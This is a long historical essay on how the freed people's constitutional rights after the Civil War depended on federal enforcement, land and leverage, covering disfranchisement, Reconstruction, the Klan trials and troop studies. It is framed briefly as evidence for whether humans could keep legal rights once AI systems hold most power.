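# Do Legal Rights Protect Groups Without Power? The Record After Emancipation, and What It Says About Humans and AI

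## What it means for a right to depend on power

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1870 and never reworded, forbids the federal government and the states from denying citizens the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". It was the last of three amendments that followed the Civil War of 1861 to 1865 and the end of slavery. The National Constitution Center's *15th Amendment* quotes Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, as viewing it "with something like amazement".

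In 1867 Congress put the defeated Southern states under army rule, and within a year the military governments registered more than 700,000 Black men, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in *Political Participation* (1968). Louisiana still had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. After the state adopted a new constitution, the number fell to 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904. For the general election of 1940, the political scientist Ralph Bunche estimated that 80,000 to 90,000 Black people voted in eight Deep Southern states, based on interviews with registrars and political leaders across the South (printed in Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, 1944). Those voters were a little over 2 percent of the states' 3.65 million Black adults, and more than half of them lived in Texas.

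The exclusion was never quite total, and it weakened before the period ended. Black registration in the South began to climb in the 1940s, and by 1956 it reached about a quarter of Black adults, compared with 60 percent of eligible whites, according to Price's *The Negro Voter in the South*. Registration hardly rose in Mississippi, where 6.7 percent of Black adults were registered just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

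For most of a lifetime, a constitutional right was in force on paper but close to worthless in practice across much of the region it was written for. It failed to protect the freed people, meaning the formerly enslaved population of the South and their descendants. Their history bears on what makes a legal right hold when the people who have it cannot enforce it themselves. Since 2009, several writers have proposed that law and property rights would go on protecting humans even after AI systems hold most economic and military power. Humans would then have rights they could not enforce, so the record of earlier groups in that position is evidence about how humans would fare.

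### Leverage, and who does the enforcing

Two kinds of power were at work in Louisiana in 1900. Formal, or de jure, power is what written law grants, such as the right to vote or sue. Actual, or de facto, power comes from wealth, organization or force, regardless of the law. In *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson use this distinction to explain how the South's old landowning elite still ran the region after losing the war, slavery and its monopoly on formal power. The elite kept its land and its advantage in education, and it was small enough for its members to act together.

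Leverage, a narrower idea than actual power, is whatever a group has that can make others worse off for ignoring its rights: labor they need, wealth, votes, arms, or strong allies. For example, white Democrats regained control of Mississippi in 1875, but Black votes could still swing results in some counties. There, the Democratic committee would consult Black leaders about how many offices they should get in return for support, an arrangement known as fusion. Under fusion, three counties still had Black legislators around 1890. The state then began removing Black voters from the rolls, which left Black leaders with much less to trade. Because the vote is both a right and a form of leverage, a group that loses it also loses a means of defending its other rights.

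A right is enforcement-dependent when it holds only while someone other than its holder is willing and able to enforce it. Every right is enforcement-dependent to some degree. A banker relies on the police too, but can also hire lawyers, fund the sheriff's opponent and move the bank, while a sharecropper in the Mississippi Delta could do none of this. The freed people's right to vote depended almost entirely on enforcement by others.

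A right depends on someone both willing and able to enforce it. Before 1957, according to the Commission on Civil Rights, private citizens had to defend the right to vote in court almost entirely by themselves and at their own expense. In 1957 Congress let the Attorney General sue on their behalf, and it strengthened that power in 1960 and 1964. But the lawsuits were slow and reached only a small share of the counties concerned, and registration rose significantly only in limited areas. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the literacy tests and let the federal government send its own examiners to list eligible voters. Registration among Mississippi's Black adults rose from 6.7 percent to 59.8 percent in under three years, although the text of the Fifteenth Amendment had not changed since 1870.

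### Four ways a right can fail

Repeal is the easiest way to see that a right depends on power. The Fifteenth Amendment is still in force, but an amendment needs statutes to give it effect, and statutes are much easier to repeal. Congress passed such statutes in 1870 and 1871. They set fines and prison terms for officials who turned away qualified voters, and they provided for federal supervisors at elections. Congress repealed most of them in 1894, as the Supreme Court recounted in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, the 1966 decision that upheld the Voting Rights Act.

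Courts can also change what a right covers without changing its text. By 1930 the Democratic Party in eleven Southern states barred Black voters from its primaries, in a region where the Democratic nominee nearly always won. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed a ban that a state party convention had adopted without instruction from the legislature. In 1944, under the same constitutional text, the Court ruled the white primary unconstitutional because the justices now counted the party's rule as the state's.

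A right can also fail because officials don't enforce it. In *Katzenbach*, the Supreme Court wrote that enforcement became "spotty and ineffective" as "fervor for racial equality waned". Mississippi newspapers even reported that mules or horses had eaten ballot boxes with unwanted majorities. Judges, like sheriffs, can fail to enforce a right. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Court held that courts of equity, which issue orders rather than award damages, could not protect a purely political right such as the vote.

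Finally, officials can evade a right through rules that never name the group they target. Mississippi's constitutional convention of 1890 required voters to give a "reasonable" interpretation of the constitution and let the registrar decide what was reasonable. Between 1895 and 1910, other Southern states added poll taxes, property qualifications, literacy tests and tests of "good character". They also required longer residence and took the vote away for more crimes, including offenses such as petty larceny that lawmakers believed Black people committed more often. This was possible because the Fifteenth Amendment forbids denying the vote on account of race, and a registrar who refused someone for that reason could always give a different one. In 1966 the Supreme Court described seven decades of such devices as "unremitting and ingenious defiance".

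These four methods differ in how much they require of the people who want to end a right. Repeal requires an open vote. Evasion requires carefully drafted laws and judges who will look only at the wording. Non-enforcement requires only that officials attend to other things. It also leaves no date on which the right ended, and someone who knew only the text of the Constitution would have seen no sign of the loss between 1870 and 1965. In practice the methods worked together. Louisiana's new rules could remove 96 percent of its Black voters from the rolls in four years because Congress had already repealed most of the laws that federal prosecutors might have used to challenge them, and the courts then declined to act.

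### Rights that may not fail together

So far we have discussed only the right to vote. The freed people had gained other rights too, and the history of those rights may differ. We distinguish four kinds: bodily freedom (above all, not being owned), property, contract, and political voice, which includes voting and holding office.

In the South after 1877, some rights survived their holders' loss of power and others did not. Acemoglu and Robinson describe an economy remarkably like the one before the war, with low wages, little schooling and a good deal of repression, and a Black population that soon lost the vote. But slavery stayed abolished as a legal institution. Any account of how rights depend on power has to explain both these losses and why they stopped short of a return to legal slavery.

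One possible explanation is that different rights require different things of other people. An employer who needs workers has some use for a labor contract, even with people he despises, but may have no use for their votes. Voting also requires more cooperation from others than most rights do, since someone has to register the voter, open the polling place and count the ballot honestly, and any of those people can refuse. Property falls somewhere in between, because a farmer can occupy land without help but needs a court when a stronger neighbor wants it.

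The kinds of power also reinforce each other. The Commission on Civil Rights notes that during and just after the Civil War, many people understood that civil and political rights would be hard to secure without economic independence. The favored way to provide that independence was to give freed people land, but the program achieved little. A century later, the Commission's investigators still found that economic dependence kept Black Southerners from freely voting or running for office in places where the law now clearly allowed both.

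### Madison and Hume

Both the problem and the suspicion of written guarantees are older than emancipation. James Madison, the main designer of the US Constitution, gave the suspicion its usual name in Federalist 48, one of the essays he wrote in 1788 to win support for ratification. In the passage, reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Madison on "Parchment Barriers" and the defence of liberty I (1788)*, he asks whether it is enough to mark out each branch's powers in the text and "trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He was writing about the legislature taking over the other branches' powers, not yet about the rights of weak groups.

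Madison told Thomas Jefferson in a letter of 17 October 1788 that bills of rights fail on exactly the occasions when people most need them. "Overbearing majorities", he wrote, had violated them in every state. Virginia's declaration of rights protected freedom of conscience, but Madison was sure that the state would have set up an official religion anyway if the legislators had found the popular majority they expected. He reasoned that where there is "an interest and power to do wrong, wrong will generally be done". Under a king, he thought, a charter of rights can help protect rights because the people are stronger than the king, and the charter rouses and unites them when he oversteps. In a republic the majority holds the votes and the force, so a minority has nobody stronger to call on.

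In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Levinson (2011) argues that relying on courts to protect rights only raises a further question, which he takes from another scholar, Matthew Stephenson, of why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Madison hoped to protect constitutional limits by giving power to officeholders whose interests would lead them to defend those limits. Levinson thinks this is incomplete, because a majority that can ignore rules about rights, which Madison had dismissed as parchment, can presumably also ignore rules about who holds office, and Madison never explained why the latter would be sturdier.

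David Hume had given a harsher version in 1751, in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume holds that the rules of justice, by which he mostly means property and promises, exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. He tests this by imagining a species living among us that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat such creatures with "gentle usage", but that we would not owe them justice and they could have no property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

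This argument contains two claims. The first is a moral claim about what the strong owe the weak, and many people would reject it. The second is about what the strong will do, and it could be true even if the moral claim is false. Hume's own examples are about conduct. Europeans in the Americas, he writes, were tempted to imagine that they stood this far above the Indians, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". This should worry anyone who hopes to rely on gentle treatment by the strong, since the Europeans abandoned that too, and did so because of a superiority they only imagined. In his other example, the weaker group does gain rights. Hume says that men in every country have the bodily force to keep women without property, but that women commonly get a share of rights because they can "break the confederacy" of men. A weak group may therefore be able to gain rights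 without matching the power of the strong, if it can divide them.

The freed people always had more power than the creatures in Hume's thought experiment. Planters needed their labor, and for some years they had votes and an army on their side. In South Carolina's first Reconstruction legislature, they held 87 seats to the whites' 69. They lost some of these sources of power and kept others, at different times, which makes their history a better test than the thought experiment.

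### Three predictions

Out of these arguments come three rival accounts of when a right will hold for people who cannot defend it.

On the bleakest account, a right lasts while its holders or their allies have leverage and lapses soon after they lose it, whatever the wording of the law. This turns Madison's remark about interest and power into a prediction. The account easily becomes unfalsifiable if the only evidence that a group had leverage is that it kept its rights. A fair test has to measure leverage separately, by counting soldiers, votes or employers short of workers, and then check whether rights changed as leverage did.

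A more hopeful account is that law holds because the strong need it among themselves. Landowners and merchants want to be able to enforce deeds and contracts against each other, and if they break the rules whenever the victim is weak, they may damage a system they rely on. If so, rights that the weak share with the strong, such as property and contract, should outlast rights that matter mainly to the weak. But Hume says that rules of justice reach only as far as they are useful and "lose their force when carried one step farther", so the strong could keep good law for themselves and deny it to everyone else. Much then depends on how easily they can separate their own group from the rest. Southern legislatures went ahead with voting restrictions even though this was difficult. Many states had to add "grandfather clauses" so that their literacy tests would not disqualify white voters as well,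 and in some Virginia precincts a new ballot designed to defeat illiterate voters led officials to throw out between a third and a half of all the votes cast.

The remaining account is that rights hold where the powerful believe in them. Madison allowed for this even in his pessimistic letter, writing that truths solemnly declared may in time become part of "the national sentiment" and counteract interest and passion. The legal scholar Chafetz, replying to Levinson, similarly faults him for looking only at material interests, when people are willing to live under a constitution partly because they feel morally obliged to. If this account is correct, a right can survive its holders' loss of leverage for as long as the powerful still believe in it, and will fail when that belief fades, even if honoring the right would require very little of them.

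Leverage and belief often fade together, as they did in the 1870s, and then every account predicts the same outcome. Cases where only one of them changes are more useful. Myrdal describes one from the years when almost no Black Southerner could vote for a governor. Black farmers did vote on federal crop controls, at the same polling places and times as whites, and whites put up little resistance. Most whites wanted crop control and knew that Black farmers would vote for it, and they had heard that keeping Black voters away would make the result illegal. White opinion about Black suffrage was probably no different on those days, but whites stood to gain from Black votes, and federal administrators were there to notice if Black voters were kept away.

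## 1865 to 1870: how freed people gained constitutional rights, and what they did not gain

Congress and the states wrote the freed people's rights into law within five years, and each measure addressed a gap left by the one before. The Thirteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in December 1865, abolished slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The historian Foner (2019) writes in *The Lost Promise of Reconstruction* that this exception inadvertently allowed a giant system of convict labor. The amendment's second section gives Congress power to enforce the ban through legislation, and the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments end with nearly the same clause. This was a large change, because before the war most Americans had expected the states to protect their liberties and had seen a strong national government as the threat. But the clause does not require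 any later Congress to use this power.

The amendment gave freed people no right to vote, to testify or to own land. Andrew Johnson, who became president when Abraham Lincoln was assassinated in April 1865, let white Southerners form new state governments without Black voters. Those governments used this gap to pass the Black Codes of 1865 and 1866. Mississippi let freed people marry, sue and own personal property, but barred them from renting farmland outside the towns and required them to carry written proof of employment each January. A worker who quit before the contract ended lost the year's wages, and anyone could arrest him and take him back to his employer for a reward. If a Black man convicted of vagrancy could not pay his fine, the sheriff hired him out to someone who would. South Carolina charged Black people for a license to do any work other than farming or domestic service.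 The Codes did not restore ownership of workers, but they weakened freed people's ability to turn an employer down, which was most of their bargaining power.

Congress answered with the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which made everyone born in the country a citizen, except "Indians not taxed" and people subject to a foreign power. The act gave citizens of every race the same right as white citizens to make contracts, sue, give evidence, and buy, lease and inherit property, according to Teaching American History's *The Civil Rights Act of 1866*. It also penalized anyone who took these rights away "under color of any law", meaning with the authority of a state law or custom. It did not grant the right to vote. Johnson vetoed the bill, complaining that it favored Black people "against the white race". The House overrode him by 122 to 41, according to Ballotpedia's *Civil Rights Act of 1866*.

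### The Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments

A later Congress could repeal a statute, and many Republicans wanted the new rights out of its reach. In June 1866, Congress passed the Fourteenth Amendment, which combined several proposals. Its first section, printed in full in the National Archives' *14th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*, makes everyone born or naturalized in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen. It also forbids states to abridge the "privileges or immunities" of citizens, take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, or deny anyone within their jurisdiction "the equal protection of the laws".

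John Bingham, the main author of that section, wanted it to make the states obey the Bill of Rights. Nobody in Congress contradicted him, but only a few members spoke on the point. The wording also left unclear whether Congress could punish private people, such as members of a mob, or only states and their officials. Courts later settled both questions, mostly against the freed people.

Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment dealt with a problem that emancipation had created. The original Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives. Once slavery ended, all four million freed people counted in full, which added about 1.6 million to the South's total. The defeated states stood to return to Congress with extra seats based on people who could not vote. Under section 2, a state that denies the vote to some of its adult male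 citizens loses seats in proportion, unless it does so because they took part in rebellion or committed another crime. South Carolina would have lost more than half its seats by excluding Black men, and Ohio almost none. Excluding women carried no penalty. Congress has never imposed the reduction on any state.

The next two sections concern the war. Section 3 barred people from office if they had sworn as officials to support the Constitution and then joined the rebellion, although Congress could lift the bar by a two-thirds vote of each house. Section 4 protected the federal debt, canceled the Confederacy's debts and ruled out compensation to former slaveholders. Section 5 gave Congress the power to enforce the amendment.

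The Fourteenth Amendment needed ratification by 28 of the 37 states. By early 1867 ten of the eleven former Confederate states had refused, which left the other 27 states one short. In March 1867 Congress passed the first Reconstruction Act over Johnson's veto. It divided those ten states into five military districts and set terms for their return. According to Equal Justice Initiative's *Military Reconstruction*, each state had to hold a convention and write a constitution that let men of all races vote. Its voters then had to approve the constitution, and its legislature had to ratify the amendment. The act, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Reconstruction Acts*, let men "of whatever race, color, or previous condition" elect the convention delegates but excluded some former Confederates.

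Black men made up 258 of the 1,027 delegates, and a majority in South Carolina. Members of the Ku Klux Klan, a white terrorist organization, attacked at least 26 of these men. The freed people's votes helped to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment, which took effect in July 1868 and secured their citizenship.

States could change these constitutions once the army left. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in February 1870, was meant to stop state majorities from taking the vote away from Black men and to extend the right to the North. Congress considered a broader version that would also have banned property and education tests for voting, but dropped it because several Northern and Western states wanted to keep their own voting restrictions. The final text left such restrictions legal.

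### Why Republicans acted when they did

The Union's victory made these gains possible. Congress refused to seat the men elected by the Southern states in 1865, so Republicans had majorities large enough to override presidential vetoes. Nearly 180,000 Black soldiers had served in the Union army, and many Northerners accepted that this gave freed people a claim to rights. The Black Codes then persuaded moderate Republicans that the South would not protect freed people unless it was forced to. A congressional committee, quoted in *First Reconstruction Act of 1867*, reported that the defeated states regretted only that they had lost "the power to continue the desperate struggle".

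Historians have long argued over how much the amendments were a matter of principle. For the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant account came from William Dunning and his colleagues at Columbia University, who attributed the amendments to a small group of vindictive Radicals. Foner (2012), in *The Supreme Court and the History of Reconstruction*, calls much of that scholarship very questionable and describes how well it suited a segregated country. He sees the amendments as a triumph for the abolitionists' idea of equal citizenship, although they were compromises written by factions with mixed feelings about equality. Congress had no Black members when it drafted them.

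A more serious argument that Republicans acted out of self-interest rests on their need for votes, not on Radical vindictiveness. Republicans had little support among white Southerners, and without Black votes they expected to lose the South and perhaps Congress. William Gillette argued in 1965 that the Fifteenth Amendment was aimed mainly at Black voters in closely divided Northern states. LaWanda and John Cox replied that Black suffrage was a liability there. White voters in Connecticut, Ohio and several other states had rejected it in referendums between 1865 and 1867, so a party that cared only about winning had good reason to avoid the subject.

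The Coxes seem right that calculation alone would not have produced the amendment. But abolitionists had held their convictions for decades without winning citizenship for anyone, and even committed Radicals changed their positions in response to events. Thaddeus Stevens, a Pennsylvania congressman and one of the most determined Radicals, declined to take up Black suffrage in a September 1865 speech. By March 1867, he was telling the House that freed people were due both land and the vote. In between, Republicans had learned what Southern governments would do without Black voters, and how badly the party needed allies in the South. Conviction and political interest both favored Black suffrage in 1867, so it is hard to say how long either would have lasted alone.

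### Forty acres

For a few months in 1865, some freed people also had land. On January 16, General William T. Sherman issued Special Field Order No. 15, which set aside the islands south of Charleston, abandoned rice fields up to thirty miles inland, and land along Florida's St. Johns River. Each family could have up to forty acres, and no white people except soldiers on duty could live in the new settlements. The order's text, in Teaching American History's *Forty Acres and a Mule*, offered only a "possessory title", a right to occupy land without full ownership, and made even that subject to the president's approval. The right openly depended on enforcement by the army, which would protect the settlers "until such time as they can protect themselves" or until Congress settled their title.

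By June about 40,000 people had settled on some 485,000 acres, according to the official in charge, whose report appears in Milestone Documents' *Special Field Order No. 15*. Congress had meanwhile created the Freedmen's Bureau in the War Department and authorized it to rent out plots of up to forty acres for three years. Tenants could then buy the land, with whatever title the government could give. That title was doubtful, because wartime law let the government confiscate a rebel's land only for his lifetime.

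Johnson pardoned former Confederates and restored their property before the three years had passed. In July 1865 the Bureau told its agents to set aside forty-acre tracts for freed people, but Johnson made it withdraw the instruction, and a new one in September ordered the land returned to pardoned owners. The Bureau's head, General Oliver O. Howard, objected but had to go to Edisto Island in South Carolina to explain the decision to the settlers.

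The National Park Service's *The Rise and Fall of the Freedmen's Bureau* reports that the Bureau provided over 400,000 acres to about 10,000 families, and that Black families kept a sixth of that land. Mother Jones' *40 Acres and a Lie* (2024) used the Bureau's records to identify by name 1,250 people who had received titles under Sherman's order, and found that the government took back nearly all of the land.

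Even without Johnson, the program would have been small. The Bureau controlled about 858,000 acres in mid-1865, roughly 1 percent of the land in the Confederacy. That was enough to give forty acres each to about 21,000 families, or 2 to 3 percent of the freed population. A larger program would have required Congress to seize the big estates.

Congress offered public land instead. The Southern Homestead Act of 1866 reserved 46 million acres in Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi for settlers. Planters had already taken the good cotton land, as Gates explains in *History of Public Land Law Development*, and much of the rest was infertile and covered in pine. A family needed money to clear the land and buy food until the first harvest. Many freed people were also bound by labor contracts until January 1, 1867, the day their preference over former Confederates ended. Edwards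 (2019) writes in *African Americans and the Southern Homestead Act* that white hostility and violence kept others away.

By 1876, when Congress repealed the Southern Homestead Act, settlers had filed 68,607 claims for 6.3 million acres but had completed claims on only about a third of that acreage. According to Bunk, a history site, nearly 28,000 people received final title, of whom 4,000 to 5,500 were Black.

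### The argument over land and the vote

Stevens had expected political rights to fail without land. In his *Speech on Reconstruction* of September 1865, he said practical equality was impossible where "a few thousand men monopolize the whole landed property". He proposed to confiscate the estate of every rebel who had fought and owned more than 200 acres or $10,000 in property. At first he wanted the proceeds mainly to pay the national debt and compensate loyal citizens. By March 1867, in *Damages to Loyal Men*, he put homesteads for freed people first, calling them "far more valuable than the immediate right of suffrage".

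Stevens reasoned that people without land had to work for their former masters on whatever terms they could get, and that an employer who controls a family's food can also control its vote. The Freedmen's Bureau offered some protection for the moment, but Stevens told the House that it could not be expected to protect them for long, since the old slaveholders hated it and it was not designed to be permanent. A family with its own farm could still refuse bad terms after the Bureau was gone.

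Most of Stevens's own party disagreed. In February 1866 he proposed giving freed people and loyal refugees forty-acre lots from public and confiscated land, and the House voted him down by 126 to 37. Two months later, the House passed the Civil Rights Act over Johnson's veto by almost the reverse margin. Many Republicans believed that free labor and equal law would let Black families buy land in time, and worried that mass confiscation would weaken property rights in general. The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish people by statute without a trial, and limits forfeiture for treason to the traitor's lifetime. Stevens answered that the South was a conquered enemy, to which those protections did not apply. Some advocates for the freed people put the vote before land, including Frederick Douglass, who argued in 1865 that slavery was not abolished until the Black man had the ballot.

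What happened on the Sea Islands supports Douglass on one point. Land gives people leverage only while they can keep it. The settlers had land before they had votes, and a president they had no say in choosing took it from them with a few orders.

The Cherokee Nation, in what is now Oklahoma, provides some evidence of what secure land would have done for freed people. It had allowed slavery and joined the Confederacy, and after the war the United States insisted that it give its former slaves free land. *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (Miller, 2022) compared these families with freed people in the South, who had started with similar levels of wealth and education. By 1880 the Cherokee freed people were richer, and the gap between Black and white wealth was much smaller there. They were also more likely to have planted fruit trees, which makes sense only for farmers who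 expect to be on the same land years later. This is good evidence that land would have reduced poverty, but much weaker evidence that it would have protected the vote. The Cherokee freed people also got their land because a stronger government demanded it for them.

In *The Geography of Opportunity after the Civil War*, Collins and Holtkamp (2025) used linked census records to follow men from 1870 to 1900. They found that Black men without property were far less likely than white men without property to acquire any. If the two groups had become owners at the same rate, the racial gap in home ownership would have almost disappeared by 1900, despite the unequal start. So starting without land mattered less than what happened afterwards, especially in cotton counties, where few Black men could find both a willing seller and credit. Stevens might have replied that a South of small Black landowners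 would have had different sellers and lenders, and census records cannot show whether he would have been right.

### What freed people could bargain with in 1870

Freed people's most dependable source of leverage was their labor. Cotton planters had no other workforce ready, and Stevens predicted that the South would become "a barren waste" if the freed people left. Freed people used this leverage to refuse gang labor under an overseer. This refusal partly led to sharecropping, in which a family farmed its own plot and gave the landowner a large share of the crop. Collins and Holtkamp quote a description of sharecropping as a balance between the freedmen's desire for autonomy and the employer's wish for reliable work. But labor gives leverage only if workers can leave and employers compete for them, and hostile legislatures had quickly tried to stop both through the Black Codes.

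Black people also outnumbered whites in South Carolina, Mississippi and, very narrowly, Louisiana, as well as in many counties elsewhere, so they had enough votes in those places to elect sheriffs and legislators. Some had been soldiers, and Republican governors were enrolling Black men in state militias. In February 1870 Hiram Revels of Mississippi became the first Black U.S. senator. But only about one in eight Americans was Black, and nine-tenths of Black Americans lived in the South, so they could not control Congress by themselves.

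Above all, freed people lacked property. Only 7 percent of Black household heads owned land in 1870. Among Southern Black men aged 18 to 60, 71 percent were laborers and 17 percent called themselves farmers. About nine in ten of those farmers owned no land. Few freed people had savings to live on during a dispute with an employer, and slavery had kept most of them from learning to read a contract.

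Freed people therefore depended heavily on the Republican Party, which held the presidency and both houses of Congress and had reasons to want Black votes. Ulysses S. Grant won the popular vote in 1868 by about 300,000, with several hundred thousand Black men voting for him. But he would have won the Electoral College without carrying a single Southern state, so Black votes helped his party but were not essential. By 1869, before the states had finished ratifying the Fifteenth Amendment, Congress had cut most of the Freedmen's Bureau's funding, and the Bureau was closing its offices.

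## 1867 to 1877: what federal force secured, and what ended when it left

Freed people gained the vote in 1867 under the protection of an army that was already shrinking. About 270,000 soldiers occupied the South in June 1865 and 87,550 in January 1866 (Bradley, *The Army and Reconstruction, 1865–1877*, 2015). South Carolina's garrison fell from 10,307 to 1,992 in less than a year (Emerging Civil War, *Echoes of Reconstruction*, 2024). By the end of 1866, 18,000 to 20,000 soldiers remained in the former Confederacy, roughly one for every 400 people, in an area that the National Park Service's *Murder, Mayhem, Voter Fraud, and Political High Jinks* compares to Western Europe. By the end of 1869 there were 11,000, according to *Was freedom road a dead end?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2026), a study of how Reconstruction affected Black Southerners' schooling, work and property.

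Soldiers could do much near their posts. Commanders removed judges and sheriffs, overruled local laws and tried white offenders in military courts. More distant places were harder to reach. The War Department had disbanded most of the cavalry early because horses were expensive, so the remaining soldiers usually had to walk. Bradley quotes an officer in South Carolina who complained that the infantry "often arrive too late to do good".

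The Freedmen's Bureau tried to serve the areas between army posts. Its agents found people work, pressed employers to pay fair wages, handed out rations, ran courts and helped set up schools. At its height it had about 900 agents for four million freed people. Most of them were army officers, so the Bureau lost staff whenever the army sent a regiment home. One Bureau official wrote that wrongs increased "just in proportion to the distance from the United States authorities". Congress stopped funding the Bureau in 1872, but some of its work lasted. By 1888, more than half of the South's 15,000 Black schoolteachers had trained at colleges the Bureau founded.

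Military government ended in each state as Congress readmitted it, and the last military district closed in 1871. An army officer who could dismiss a sheriff in 1867 could now act only at the request of a governor or federal marshal, or on the president's order. Any federal protection for Black voters would now have to come mainly through the courts.

### Prosecuting the Klan

Congress passed three Enforcement Acts in 1870 and 1871. The first made it a crime to use force, bribery or threats to stop a man from casting a vote protected by the Fifteenth Amendment. Its fifth section, as reproduced on GovInfo, the federal government's document archive, specifically named threats to fire a worker, evict him, or refuse to renew his lease or labor contract. Congress understood that freed people's poverty put their votes at risk. The next section made it a crime to conspire, or go about in disguise,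 to stop citizens from using their constitutional rights. The second act put congressional elections under federal supervision. The third, the Ku Klux Klan Act of April 1871, punished conspiracies to deny people the equal protection of the laws. It also let the president suspend habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge decide whether his detention is lawful.

The Department of Justice, which Congress created in June 1870, had to bring the cases. The legal historian Jed Shugerman argues that its founding hurt Reconstruction. The government had spent more than $800,000 on private lawyers between 1864 and 1869, and the new law ended that practice while adding only one senior lawyer, the Solicitor General. Spaulding (2026), in *Reconstruction Enforcement and the Founding of the Department of Justice*, replies that the law still let the Attorney General commission extra lawyers when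 needed. Congress also gave the department an additional $1 million in 1871 and $1.2 million in 1872, far more than it had ever spent on private lawyers. Spaulding's argument is stronger, though he accepts that the money never matched the scale of the violence.

Federal courts handled 43 cases under the Enforcement Acts in 1870 and 271 in 1871. Committed prosecutors did very well before sympathetic judges, but in northern Mississippi the federal judge usually sent convicted men home with a $25 fine and a bond to keep the peace.

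The largest federal effort was in the South Carolina upcountry, and the Federal Judicial Center's *The South Carolina Ku Klux Klan Trials of 1871–1872* describes it. Black men had voted in large numbers in the state election of 1870, and the Republican governor had armed Black militia companies to protect them. White men of every class joined the Klan. They rode out at night to whip, rape and murder, and made their victims promise to give up politics. Grant sent soldiers, but local whites, including the police, would not help find suspects. In October 1871 Grant suspended habeas corpus in the upcountry counties, and by the end of the year the army had arrested more than 600 men.

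Jurors had to swear that they had never aided such a conspiracy. This kept many white men off the juries, which had Black majorities. Attorney General Amos Akerman told prosecutors to concentrate on the ringleaders and the worst crimes, but many leaders had fled when they heard of Grant's proclamation. In the court's first two terms, prosecutors obtained 67 guilty pleas and convicted more than 20 men at trial. The longest sentences were ten years. In late 1872 the court still had 1,188 cases pending, and prosecutors began to drop them.

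Even so, the raids stopped, and South Carolina had a fair election in 1872. Fewer than a hundred convictions had broken up a terrorist campaign that much of the white population supported. The convictions probably worked because Klansmen expected more, and that expectation could last only as long as the government seemed determined to keep prosecuting.

Across the South, prosecutions kept rising for another year. The State of Michigan's *Supreme Court Cases* (2023) gives these totals for federal voting-rights prosecutions, taken from the historian Xi Wang. They differ somewhat from the case count above because the two historians counted different things.

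| Year | 1871 | 1872 | 1873 | 1874 | 1875 | 1876 | 1877 | 1878 | 1879 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | 206 | 603 | 1,148 | 890 | 216 | 108 | 133 | 23 | 93 | 53 |

### What troops and Bureau offices changed

Three recent studies try to measure how much federal force mattered in general, which one state's experience cannot show. They compare counties that had federal troops with counties that did not. All three use the same data, which the historians Gregory Downs and Scott Nesbit assembled from the army's monthly reports. According to Mapping Occupation's *Methods*, the reports record where soldiers were, how many there were and how long they stayed.

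The comparison is difficult because the army did not choose these places at random. A simple comparison would understate the soldiers' effect if commanders sent them to the most violent counties, and overstate it if commanders preferred towns on railroads, where Black families had better prospects anyway.

More than a thousand Black men won seats in the Southern constitutional conventions and state legislatures between 1868 and 1878. *Sustaining Democracy with Force* (Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso, 2021) matched these men's counties with the locations of army posts in each election cycle and found that counties with troops nearby elected more Black representatives. Troops also added to the effect of other advantages, such as a Freedmen's Bureau office or a sizable free Black population before the war.

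To deal with the placement problem, the study followed the same counties over time as the army closed posts. *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, a Broadstreet article by one of the researchers, explains that the number of posts in the South fell from about 200 in 1871 to 70 by 1876, mostly because Congress had shrunk the army. If a post closed for that reason and the county then elected fewer Black legislators, the loss of the soldiers is a plausible cause. The design is good, but its weakness is that Congress decided roughly how many posts would close, while the army decided which ones. If commanders kept posts in counties where Republicans could still win, that choice would explain part of the difference between counties that kept their posts and counties that lost them.

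Frieden and colleagues studied ordinary Black families in about 850 counties. Their measure of troop presence accounts for railroads and cavalry, which let a garrison reach more distant places. In 1880, about 21 percent of Black children between 6 and 16 were in school in the average county, and the share was 2.4 percentage points higher where the Freedmen's Bureau had once had an office. Only 6.3 percent of Black men worked in better-paid occupations, and that share was 2.8 points higher in counties that had had a Bureau office.

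Some of these differences lasted. For every 80 or so additional soldiers within reach of a county during Reconstruction, the share of its Black farmers who owned their farms in 1900 was 2.3 percentage points higher. The researchers think schools explain much of the persistence. Counties with more troops and Bureau offices had more Republican votes, and counties that Republicans carried in 1870 taxed property about a third more heavily than average. Where taxes were higher, more Black children attended school. Counties with more Black children in school in 1870 also had more Black men in better jobs in 1910, when most of those men could no longer vote but still had their education.

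This evidence is weaker than the evidence on elections. Frieden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that troops and offices were placed independently of local conditions. They adjust for each county's location, its suitability for cotton, and its Black and free Black population in 1860. But the Bureau tended to choose accessible administrative centers, where a Black carpenter or teacher would probably have found more work even without a Bureau office. Their full model explains only 9 percent of the variation in school attendance between counties.

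They also argue that federal force achieved less in cotton country because planters there stayed powerful. That may well be true, but their main tables show only that Black people did worse in cotton counties. To show that soldiers did less good there, they would need to compare cotton counties with many soldiers to cotton counties with few.

### The retreat, 1873 to 1878

The government began to give up on enforcement while it was still winning cases. George Williams, who had replaced Akerman as Attorney General in December 1871, decided in 1873 to cut back civil rights prosecutions. He cited the cost and a growing belief among white Americans that Washington was interfering too much in the South. That summer Grant offered clemency to Klansmen who had not yet stood trial and pardons to those serving sentences. According to Spaulding, Grant and Williams seem to have been open to Southern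 Democrats' argument that prosecutions caused the violence and that ending them would bring peace.

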